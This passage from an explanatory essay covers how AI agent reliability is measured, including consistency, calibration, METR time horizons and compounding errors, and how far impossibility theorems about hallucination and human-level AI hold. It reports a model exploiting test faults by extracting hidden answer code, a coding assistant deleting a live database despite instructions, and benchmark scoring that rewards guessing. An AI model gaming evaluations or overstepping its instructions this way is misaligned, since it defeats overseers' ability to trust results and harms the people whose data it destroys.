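| Measure | Erratic system | Consistent system |
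|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| At least one success in eight runs | Nearly 1 (1 − 0.1⁸) | 0.9 |
| Eight successes in eight runs | 0.43 (0.9⁸) | 0.9 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k is useful when someone can recognise a correct answer and discard the others, as when a programmer runs automatic tests on eight versions of a program. Pass^k is useful when every run must succeed, as when eight customers ask an airline the same question about refunds.

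Outcome consistency comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. If p is the success rate on one task over repeated runs, the task's score is

(2p − 1)²

and the system's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if half the runs succeed. For the erratic system this gives (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64. A system that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the measure means little unless accuracy appears next to it.

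Running each task only a few times makes systems look more consistent than they are. On average, with five runs per task, the erratic system would score about 0.71 instead of 0.64, and a system that succeeded half the time on every task would score 0.2 instead of 0.

Published results often include only one of these measures. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reported that its new model answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet analysis test correctly on all five attempts. A fully consistent system with this result would have an average accuracy of 62.5%. A system with the same chance of success on every question would need an average of 91%, since 0.91⁵ is about 0.62. These systems would need quite different improvements, and the pass^5 figure alone doesn't show which one the model resembles.

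### Twelve measures and fifteen models

Rabanser and colleagues studied agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a web browser or a booking system. They found four concerns that recur when engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants and other dangerous machinery, and turned those concerns into twelve measures. Every score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Measure | What it captures |
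|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How little cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy kept when tools time out or return errors |
| | Environment | Accuracy kept when data formats or tool interfaces change |
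| | Prompt | Accuracy kept when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether tasks with 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time |
| | Discrimination | How often a success has higher confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when the agent does break a rule |

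The overall score averages the first three dimensions. Safety stays separate, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1%. The robustness tests are small, deliberate distribution shifts, so a low score on them calls for the same follow-up as a low score under any other shift.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

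Rabanser and colleagues had each agent attempt every task five times. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, to zero where the model allowed it. Results still varied, since rounding and the load on the provider's servers can change an output. They also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the formats of dates and other data. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. They used another language model, GPT-4o, to check the records of each run for rule violations.

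Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. The gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The separate measures moved differently:

- **Calibration** improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. Many older models had been overconfident.
- **Compliance** also improved. The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common remaining violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.
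- **Outcome consistency** stayed low. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order.
- **Discrimination** improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.
- **Robustness** to faults and changed formats was already high for most models, while rewording the instructions still caused trouble for many of them.

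A model can be well calibrated but poor at discrimination, which means its confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose the depot's model gets 90% of logs right and reports 90% confidence on every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but staff can't use its confidence to decide which logs to check.

The result on consistency is harder to interpret. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task. The formula may also be a reason. A task scores 1 if a weak model always fails it but 0 if a better model solves it half the time, though most users would prefer the better model. Scores could therefore stay flat despite progress on tasks that models had partly mastered. Comparing pass^5 with average accuracy would help check this.

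Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow sample of what agents do, that they tested only one harness per benchmark, and that a language model acting as judge can make mistakes. Other researchers might choose different measures and weights from theirs. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. With only 26 tasks on τ-bench, a single task changes a score by almost four percentage points. The newest model in the study dates from May 2026, so the results may not hold for later models.

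### Would more capable models simply be reliable?

Reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy because two imperfect models with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. If one always fails on the same identifiable tasks, its users can keep those tasks away from it. Some people object that a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is always right is always consistent and can safely report complete confidence, but they reply that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks and that researchers keep introducing harder ones.

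The objection becomes stronger for outcome consistency well before accuracy is perfect. If average accuracy is a, and a is above one half, outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.16 at 70% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%, so a very accurate system can be only slightly inconsistent. High accuracy doesn't limit harm in the same way. An agent could be right 99% of the time and delete a company's records in the remaining 1%. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Robustness also has to be tested separately, because high accuracy on the original instructions doesn't guarantee high accuracy on reworded ones.

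### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, drew a much stronger conclusion from small error rates. In 2023 he presented a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", about language models that write one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and no later token can bring it back. An answer of n tokens is then right with probability

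(1 − e)ⁿ

which shrinks exponentially as n grows. The same formula applies to a task with n steps. If each step has a 1% chance of error, a 100-step task succeeds only 37% of the time.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the assumptions that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that a single error ruins the task.

A system can correct some errors as they occur by voting. Suppose three copies of a model answer at every step, each with an error rate e of 1%, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, a step goes wrong only when at least two copies err, which has a probability of 3e²(1 − e) + e³, or about 0.03%. A 100-step task that needs every step to be right then succeeds 97% of the time. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If all three share half of their 1% error, perhaps because they misread the same abbreviation,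 voting can't correct the shared half, and the task succeeds only about 60% of the time.

| How the system decides each step | Error per step | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1% | 37% |
| Majority of three, all errors independent | 0.03% | 97% |
| Majority of three, half of the error shared | 0.51% | 60% |

Adding voters hardly helps in the last case, because the shared errors alone limit success to 61% (0.995¹⁰⁰). Voting can work over very long tasks when the errors are mostly independent. One system that voted at every step completed a puzzle of more than a million steps without a mistake.

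Recovering from errors has a similar effect. If the system notices and repairs 90% of its errors before they do any harm, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the 100-step task succeeds 90% of the time. We can check LeCun's argument against models that write long chains of thought. If a model is right 90% of the time after writing 10,000 tokens, then either it makes only about one error per 100,000 tokens or it corrects some of its mistakes. In both cases, accumulating errors don't make it likely to fail at that length.

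Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to make an optimistic point. If p is the accuracy on each step, the number of steps a model can complete with probability s is about

ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, the model has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9% that rises to 693 steps. An improvement of less than one percentage point would look unimportant on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

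They then tested whether accuracy really stays constant. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 common words. At every turn it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. The model didn't need to plan anything or know any facts, so failures had to come from carrying out the steps. All but the smallest of the open models tested were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

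Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, partly because of what Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They replaced a model's earlier answers with a controlled mixture of right and wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model made new ones. Larger models were more accurate after long histories without errors, but their own mistakes still made further mistakes more likely. The error rate was therefore not constant and the errors were not independent, so the simple formula overestimates how reliable these models are.

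The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may lead models to complete the task successfully instead of continuing a pattern, or that the models may not use their earlier answers. In a separate test, models had to add as many numbers as possible in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it was about one in 10,000 steps. Large models that had to answer directly completed no more than six steps.

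Majority voting helped only slightly when Sinha and colleagues tried it with Gemma3-12B, using about as many tokens as a chain of thought. Shared errors would explain this, but the researchers didn't measure how much of the error was shared.

These results come from one artificial task and models from 2025. When Sinha and colleagues read records of failed runs on more realistic benchmarks, they estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, but it is much harder to judge whether a single step is correct on those benchmarks. They also note that fine-tuning might change the results, so they don't regard the failures as inherent to transformers. LeCun's formula is therefore useful for working out what long tasks require, but it doesn't prove that language models can't complete them.

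### A half-life for agents

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task an agent can complete. It times human experts on a set of tasks and gives the agent the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which the agent should succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it should succeed four times out of five. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran each model about eight times per task and fitted a curve relating success to the logarithm of the human time.

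A model with a 50% horizon of five hours fails half of the tasks that take a person five hours. It can't necessarily work on its own for five hours.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for these curves. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

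2^(−t/T)

where T is the 50% horizon. This is LeCun's formula in continuous form, with minutes in place of tokens, and T works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. If the task takes twice as long, the success rate is squared. An agent with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work has a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Setting the success rate to 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of 0.32T. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of T and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. When Ord wrote, the 50% horizon was doubling every seven months, so he estimated that an agent would reach 99% reliability at a given task length about four years after reaching 50%.

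Ord's formula worked fairly well for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR estimated that model's 50% horizon at 59 minutes, so the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15. The formula did much worse for Claude Opus 4.5. METR first estimated that model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was only 27. Someone who knew only the 50% horizon and used the formula would have greatly overestimated the length of task that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete 80% of the time.

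Ord has since changed his mind. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second number, k, to the formula:

2^(−(t/T)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 is 44 minutes, which is closer to METR's 27 but still too high. A value of about 0.48 would fit both of METR's figures. Ord had also expected this model to have a lower, more human-like k, and was puzzled when the estimate was similar to that of other agents. He thinks noise in the data may explain this.

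The choice of formula matters most at high reliability. With a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the 99% horizon is about 4 minutes if the failure rate is constant and about 15 seconds if k is 0.6. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain, although much useful work requires that reliability.

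The falling failure rate may not be real either, as Ord noted in his first paper. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, but half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. The agent would succeed on 58% of two-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks, whereas a single constant rate fitted to the two-hour figure would predict only 12% at eight hours. The differences in difficulty between tasks are enough to make the agent appear more dependable as it goes on.

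Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no curve of METR's kind can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task give more information. If the rate is constant within each task, two successful runs of one task are as likely as one successful run of a task twice as long, so the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time should be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which that length was shorter than the ordinary horizon by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. This suggests a failure rate that rises as the task goes on, the opposite of what Ord now thinks, but it could also mean that human time is a poor measure of how hard a task is for an AI agent. Zhao's calculations depend on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm, and for METR's newer set of tasks the result depends on how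 METR obtained the human times.

Zhao also cites a finding that repeated runs of a model on one of METR's tasks all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. METR's agents therefore fail consistently on particular tasks more often than chance would suggest. Retrying would help them less than their average accuracy implies, unless part of the agreement comes from runs that METR launched together and that shared a technical fault.

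### What METR's latest figures mean

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, with a new set of tasks and estimates for 14 models. Most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error. The 50% horizon for Opus 4.5 rose to 5 hours 20 minutes. A correction in March then reduced recent models' values by up to 20%. By May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks because too few are long enough.

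Cheating has also made the estimates less certain. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model had exploited faults in the test. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. Such a run may count as a success on the benchmark, but an employer would probably consider it a serious failure. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness.

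The tasks are another limitation. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that the original tasks all involved software engineering or research, and that AI capabilities vary greatly between kinds of task. Ord adds that a computer could score every task and that the agents never had to work with other agents.

METR tried to address some of this in November 2026 with an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

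In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmark horizons give a misleading picture of real work. Using data on how OpenAI's staff use its models, he reports that between June and October 2026 the task length at which the models succeeded 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Real work often has unclear goals, and automatically scored benchmarks tend to exclude such tasks. The comparison relies on four months of data from one company, so it is better evidence that benchmark horizons don't transfer directly to the workplace than it is evidence about the long-term trend.

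None of these figures shows why a system failed. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use. A short horizon could therefore come from poor planning, lack of knowledge or random slips, and someone would have to examine the failed runs to tell these apart.

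### What the harness can repair

Many failures that look like weaknesses of a model disappear when engineers change the harness. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The depot's engineer can try several repairs without training the model further.

Retries help an erratic system if a check can detect wrong answers. With a perfect check, one that is right 90% of the time reaches 99% with one retry and 99.9% with two. A consistent system gains nothing, because it fails on the same logs again. Most checks miss some errors. If a check accepts every right answer but catches only 80% of the wrong ones, the erratic system can't exceed 97.8%, even with unlimited retries.

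Checks work best when they don't depend on the model that made the mistake. A few lines of code can reject any answer that puts one parcel in two lockers, though they won't detect two parcels that have been swapped. Asking the model to check itself is less dependable. When Sinha and colleagues prompted models to recalculate their earlier totals at every turn, some did better at first but then ran out of space for text, and others made new mistakes in the recalculation.

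Tools can remove a source of error. The model could turn each untidy log into a plain list of swaps, and an ordinary program could then track the parcels without error. The remaining mistakes would come from reading the log, which is the part that needs a language model.

**A shorter history** can prevent self-conditioning. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, models did better when they saw only the most recent turns. This would also work for the depot, because the next arrangement depends only on the current one and the next swap. It wouldn't work for a task that requires information from the beginning at the end, and it wouldn't correct an arrangement the model had already recorded wrongly.

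A harness can't supply information that is missing from the input, such as a swap that staff forgot to record. Voting can't remove errors that all the voters share, and a retry can't undo an action such as sending a parcel to the wrong city. The harness can also introduce failures. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe agents that rely on outdated notes, skip a check, retry without limit or ask for help too late. They recommend safeguards such as automatic validation and rolling back changes. They also cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so engineers can't calculate a system's reliability by multiplying its parts' error rates as if the failures were independent.

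Pan and colleagues argue that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence from the exact system in use. If the supplier updates the model or someone changes the prompt, the old evidence may no longer apply. The engineer should therefore keep a fixed set of real logs and run each one several times after every change.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

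How reliable a system needs to be depends largely on whether a person reviews its output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because programmers check their suggestions. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it acts alone. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a system recognises that it can't complete a task properly and passes the task to a person.

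Checking an answer is worthwhile only if it takes less effort than producing the answer. If a depot worker uses the answer to find a parcel, opening the locker shows at once whether it was right, so a 10% error rate is only a nuisance. But checking the answer against a log of 200 swaps would take about as long as doing the task by hand.

A model's confidence can reduce the amount of checking if it discriminates well, meaning that it is usually lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Suppose a model handles 1,000 logs a day and gets 100 wrong, and staff have time to check 200. If the 200 answers with the lowest confidence contain 80 of the errors, and staff correct them all, the final accuracy is 98%. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, those 200 will contain only about 20 errors, and the final accuracy is about 92%. The weak discrimination that Rabanser and colleagues found on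 GAIA therefore means staff must check more answers to catch the same number of errors, even when the model's average confidence matches its accuracy.

Suppose the depot instead lets the system send parcels out automatically. At 1,000 logs a day and 90% accuracy, 100 parcels a day could go to the wrong place, and nobody would notice until customers complained. If the depot can tolerate only one error in 10,000, the engineer would need about 30,000 runs in a row without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the system meets that standard. That would take a month of real logs with checked answers, during which nobody could change the model, the prompt or the harness.

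## Reading impossibility theorems about hallucination and human-level AI

Even a month of logs without a failure can't show that the depot's system will never make a mistake. Some researchers have tried to settle such questions by proof, arguing that every language model must sometimes produce false statements, known as hallucinations, or that nobody can feasibly build human-level AI by training on data. Critics accept most of the mathematics but dispute what follows from it.

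### Six questions to ask

A proof that an eight-digit pocket calculator fails on infinitely many sums would give little support to a newspaper headline saying that calculators can't add, and six questions show why.

1. **What object does the theorem model?** Here it is the calculator alone. A shopper who also has a pencil can add longer numbers in pieces.
2. **What counts as failure?** A single missing sum is enough, however long the numbers are.
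3. **Does the theorem concern the worst case or typical inputs?** The proof only needs numbers that are too long for the display, so it concerns the worst case.
4. **How large is the failing set?** It is infinite if one counts sums, but close to zero if one weights each sum by how often people enter it.
5. **Do the systems in use meet the assumptions?** Eight-digit calculators do, but AI systems often don't meet the assumptions of theorems about them. Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* gives the example of Hector Zenil's theorem that models which keep training on their own output deteriorate. The proof assumes that the share of fresh outside data shrinks to zero. Engineers who train a model on its own programs can run tests on those programs, and the test results supply outside information.
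6. **Would the same proof rule out something known to work?** Every finite machine fails on infinitely many sums, including the computers that banks use to add up accounts. The proof therefore can't show that calculators are useless for adding.

### No free lunch

The sixth question is especially useful because it can expose a bad inference before anyone finds the faulty step. David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem is a good example. Suppose a learner is predicting a yes-or-no function of three bits, which has eight possible inputs. It sees the correct answers for five inputs and has to predict the other three. Eight functions fit what it has seen, one for each way of filling in the missing answers. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets all three right for one of these functions, two right for three, one right for three, and none right for one. The average is 1.5 out of three, the same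 as tossing a coin.

The same counting works for any number of inputs. Every learning method, including always answering "no", does equally well on inputs outside its training data when averaged over all functions.

The theorem shows that learning requires an inductive bias, but it doesn't show that a suitable one is hard to find. Spam filters and the network that Bai and colleagues trained to multiply both learned from examples, so the theorem can't rule out such learning. Its average over all functions doesn't predict performance on the functions people care about. Almost all functions of 30 bits have no pattern, and writing one down takes about a billion bits. The tasks people want machines to learn are a tiny and much more orderly minority. A learner can do well on those tasks if its inductive bias favours them, though it will do worse on others.

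### Learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a much more ambitious claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They say they have proved that creating human-like or human-level AI through machine learning is intractable, meaning that the time and data required grow so quickly with the complexity of the situations involved that no realistic amount would be enough.

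Their proof gives an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, every advantage. She has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She draws pairs of a situation s and a human behaviour b from a distribution D, where n bits describe each situation. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than K, for which

Pr[A(s) is something a person might do in s] ≥ chance + ε(n)

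The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than one divided by some power of n. If there are two possible behaviours, situations are 100 bits long and ε(n) = 1/n, a program that is right 51% of the time would pass. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed on every attempt, as long as her chance of success isn't negligible.

The proof links her task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can draw samples (x, y), where y is a single bit, and knows that one of two things is true. Either some fast program of length at most k predicts y from x every time, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin. The solver has to decide which. Shuichi Hirahara's work from 2022 implies that this puzzle is NP-hard, so it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems in Blum and Rivest's theorem about training. If Ingenia had a fast method M, it would also solve the puzzle:

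1. Give M the puzzle's samples, treating x as the situation and y as the behaviour, and set K equal to k.
2. Test the program that M returns on fresh samples.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the best program.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats chance, and "chance" otherwise.

Suppose that, whenever a perfect program exists, one in ten runs of M finds a program that is right 55% of the time. The chance that fifty runs all fail is then about 0.5%, and 10,000 fresh samples are easily enough to tell 55% from 50%. If no short program beats chance, M can't return one that does. Running M fifty times and testing the results would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. If they are right, no such M exists.

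Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the first step. M only has to learn from human behaviour, but the reduction gives it samples from an arbitrary distribution. A method might work on human behaviour and fail on Hirahara's puzzles. The argument works if M has to work on every distribution that a fast program can sample, but then it shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

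Guerzhoy supports the objection with the sixth question. The proof uses no facts about people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels of ImageNet photographs" and prove that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, even though neural networks have been learning to classify it since 2012.

The proof doesn't establish the published conclusion, because the same substitution would also "prove" an easy problem intractable. Guerzhoy's second example is deciding whether an image's average brightness is below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, which is easy to learn for images of any size. A defender could dismiss the ImageNet example because intractability is about how difficulty grows with input size, and ImageNet photographs have a limited size. Van Rooij and colleagues also accept that simple situations may be manageable. But the brightness problem stays easy even when image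 size is unlimited, so this defence doesn't cover it.

One might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour must include some patterns that are hard to learn. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for long calculations. If the data include their written steps, learning may become much easier, as it did when Kim and Suzuki supplied intermediate labels for parity. If the data leave out the steps, or a secret key that someone used to encrypt a message, learning may be impossible for reasons unrelated to intelligence. To repair the proof, one would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and prove that this particular distribution is hard to learn. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that it is easy to learn.

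The reduction also depends on the limit on program length. In the second case of the puzzle, no program of length at most k beats chance, but a longer one might. The reduction therefore does not cover a learner that is allowed to return much longer programs, just as Blum and Rivest's theorem does not cover larger networks.

A Neerlandistiek report (2024) on a talk by van Rooij states the theorem in a weaker form, in which learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This wording does not rule out a class of models whose inductive bias happens to suit human behaviour. However, in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest describe AI systems as "decoys" that cannot scale.

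The objection doesn't affect van Rooij and colleagues' argument that, even if human thought is a form of computation, it doesn't follow that engineers will inevitably reproduce it. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved they will. But their claim that existing systems must be wrong in exponentially many situations does depend on the theorem applying to human behaviour. If it doesn't apply, only tests of the systems can support that claim. The formal task is also about imitating humans, whereas a chess program that learns by playing against itself can beat every human player without predicting what a human would do.

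### A truth designed to contradict the model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli ask in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) whether any training procedure could remove hallucination completely. In their formal world, every input s has exactly one correct output f(s), and some computer program can compute f. A model is any program that always gives an output, whatever its architecture. It hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one input wrong.

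The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor invented to show that nobody can list all the real numbers. Write down all the models in some set, at every stage of training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on. Write down all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Then fill in a table of what each model answers:

| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₀ | **yes** | no | yes |
| h₁ | no | **no** | yes |
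| h₂ | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth f | no | yes | no |

The last row gives the true answers, each the opposite of the bold diagonal answer in its column. The truth therefore differs from h₀ on s₀, from h₁ on s₁, and so on for every model in the list. When more than two answers are possible, Xu and colleagues can choose each f(sᵢ) to differ from the answers of all the models from h₀ to hᵢ. Model hₖ is then wrong on every input from sₖ onwards.

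The proof is correct, but the truth it concerns is very peculiar. For every list of models there is some f that they all fail to match, but f is constructed from their answers, whereas whether a shark is a mammal doesn't depend on what a model answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which repeats the argument, acknowledges that the argument presumes a truth outside the set of models. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) describes the result as a "nemesis" query for each model, which is clearly a worst case.

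The sixth question shows the problem, because an ordinary program that always adds two numbers correctly also "hallucinates" under this definition. One can define a truth that disagrees with its output, but that doesn't mean the program can't add. The theorem rules out a learner that gets every computable function right, which is a much higher standard than answering the questions people actually ask.

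Xu and colleagues state several of the limits themselves. Their main theorem applies to models that learn only from pairs of inputs and outputs, and they say it doesn't apply when a model receives extra information from databases, search engines or other tools. A model can also avoid hallucinating entirely by never answering. They add that the theorem doesn't explain errors on problems within a model's computational abilities, which presumably include most questions about dates and names. But they also conclude that hallucination is inevitable in the real world, reasoning that the formal world is part of it, so this claim didn't originate with the newspapers that repeated it.

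They also list tasks that a model would fail for more ordinary reasons. One is to write out every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. There are 2ⁿ such strings, or about 10¹⁵ when n is 50. No computer program, including a language model, can produce that list in a reasonable time.

### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

A model can fail on infinitely many inputs that almost never occur. Suppose people ask question s₀ half the time, s₁ a quarter of the time, s₂ an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong only on the questions from s₂₀ onwards fails on infinitely many questions, but its error rate is 1/2²⁰, about one in a million.

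Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) base their reply on this distinction in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They first strengthen the negative result by constructing a single truth that every possible model gets wrong on infinitely many inputs. No program can compute this truth, because such a program would be a model that got everything right. They then prove that training can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small, even for this truth.

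Their proof uses a method they call the rote memoriser, which stores every question in the training data with its answer. When given a stored question, it returns the stored answer, and otherwise it returns an empty string. There are finitely many questions below any given length, so with enough training examples the memoriser will have stored nearly all the short questions that people are likely to ask. Very long questions are rare, so failing on them adds little to the error rate.

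The proof assumes that all training answers are correct, that later questions come from the same distribution, and that there is enough data. It assumes nothing about grammar, facts or whether the truth is computable. Having enough data may require a huge amount, since an alphabet of 27 symbols allows about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues accept this, and use a no-free-lunch argument to show that no method can do much better in the worst case without further assumptions. If nothing is known about how long the questions tend to be, nobody can say in advance how much data will be enough.

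So the theorem offers little practical reassurance, and Suzuki and colleagues don't recommend the rote memoriser. But the theorem does rule out the diagonal argument as an explanation for frequent hallucination, because it shows that better data and training can reduce the rate to nearly zero. The errors people encounter must therefore come from the data, the training method or the cost of computation, and a company can investigate all three.

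### Rare facts and tests that reward guessing

A statistical argument by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala explains everyday hallucinations better. Xu and colleagues describe it as a lower bound on the hallucination rate of calibrated models, which holds even if the training data contain no errors. A model is calibrated in this sense if the probabilities it gives to different kinds of statement match how often those statements occur in text. The term doesn't refer here to the confidence an agent reports after finishing a task.

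Suppose the training text contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them give a birthday that appears nowhere else in the text. A standard estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good puts the chance that the next such statement will give a new birthday at about 2,000/10,000, or 20%. A calibrated model therefore has to give about 20% of its probability to birthdays that aren't in the training text. It can't infer those birthdays, so nearly all of that probability goes to wrong dates, and about a fifth of the birthdays it generates will be false.

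The argument applies to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. It doesn't apply to sums, because a model can learn a rule for them. A model can also avoid the problem by looking up a birthday or saying that it doesn't know.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues, attributes models' frequent guessing to the way benchmarks score answers. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". Developers who train and select models for high scores will tend to get models that guess.

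Taking away points for wrong answers would change this. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident. If it loses three, the threshold is 75%. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the threshold in their instructions, so that a model can abstain when its confidence is below it.

This account makes two testable predictions that don't follow from the diagonal argument. Models that answer from memory should make more mistakes about facts that appear once in the training data than about facts that appear often, and changing the scoring should change how often models guess. The account also suggests that the depot's engineer could reward the model for flagging unclear logs, instead of scoring every log only as right or wrong, which would encourage it to pass those logs to staff.

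### Computation per token

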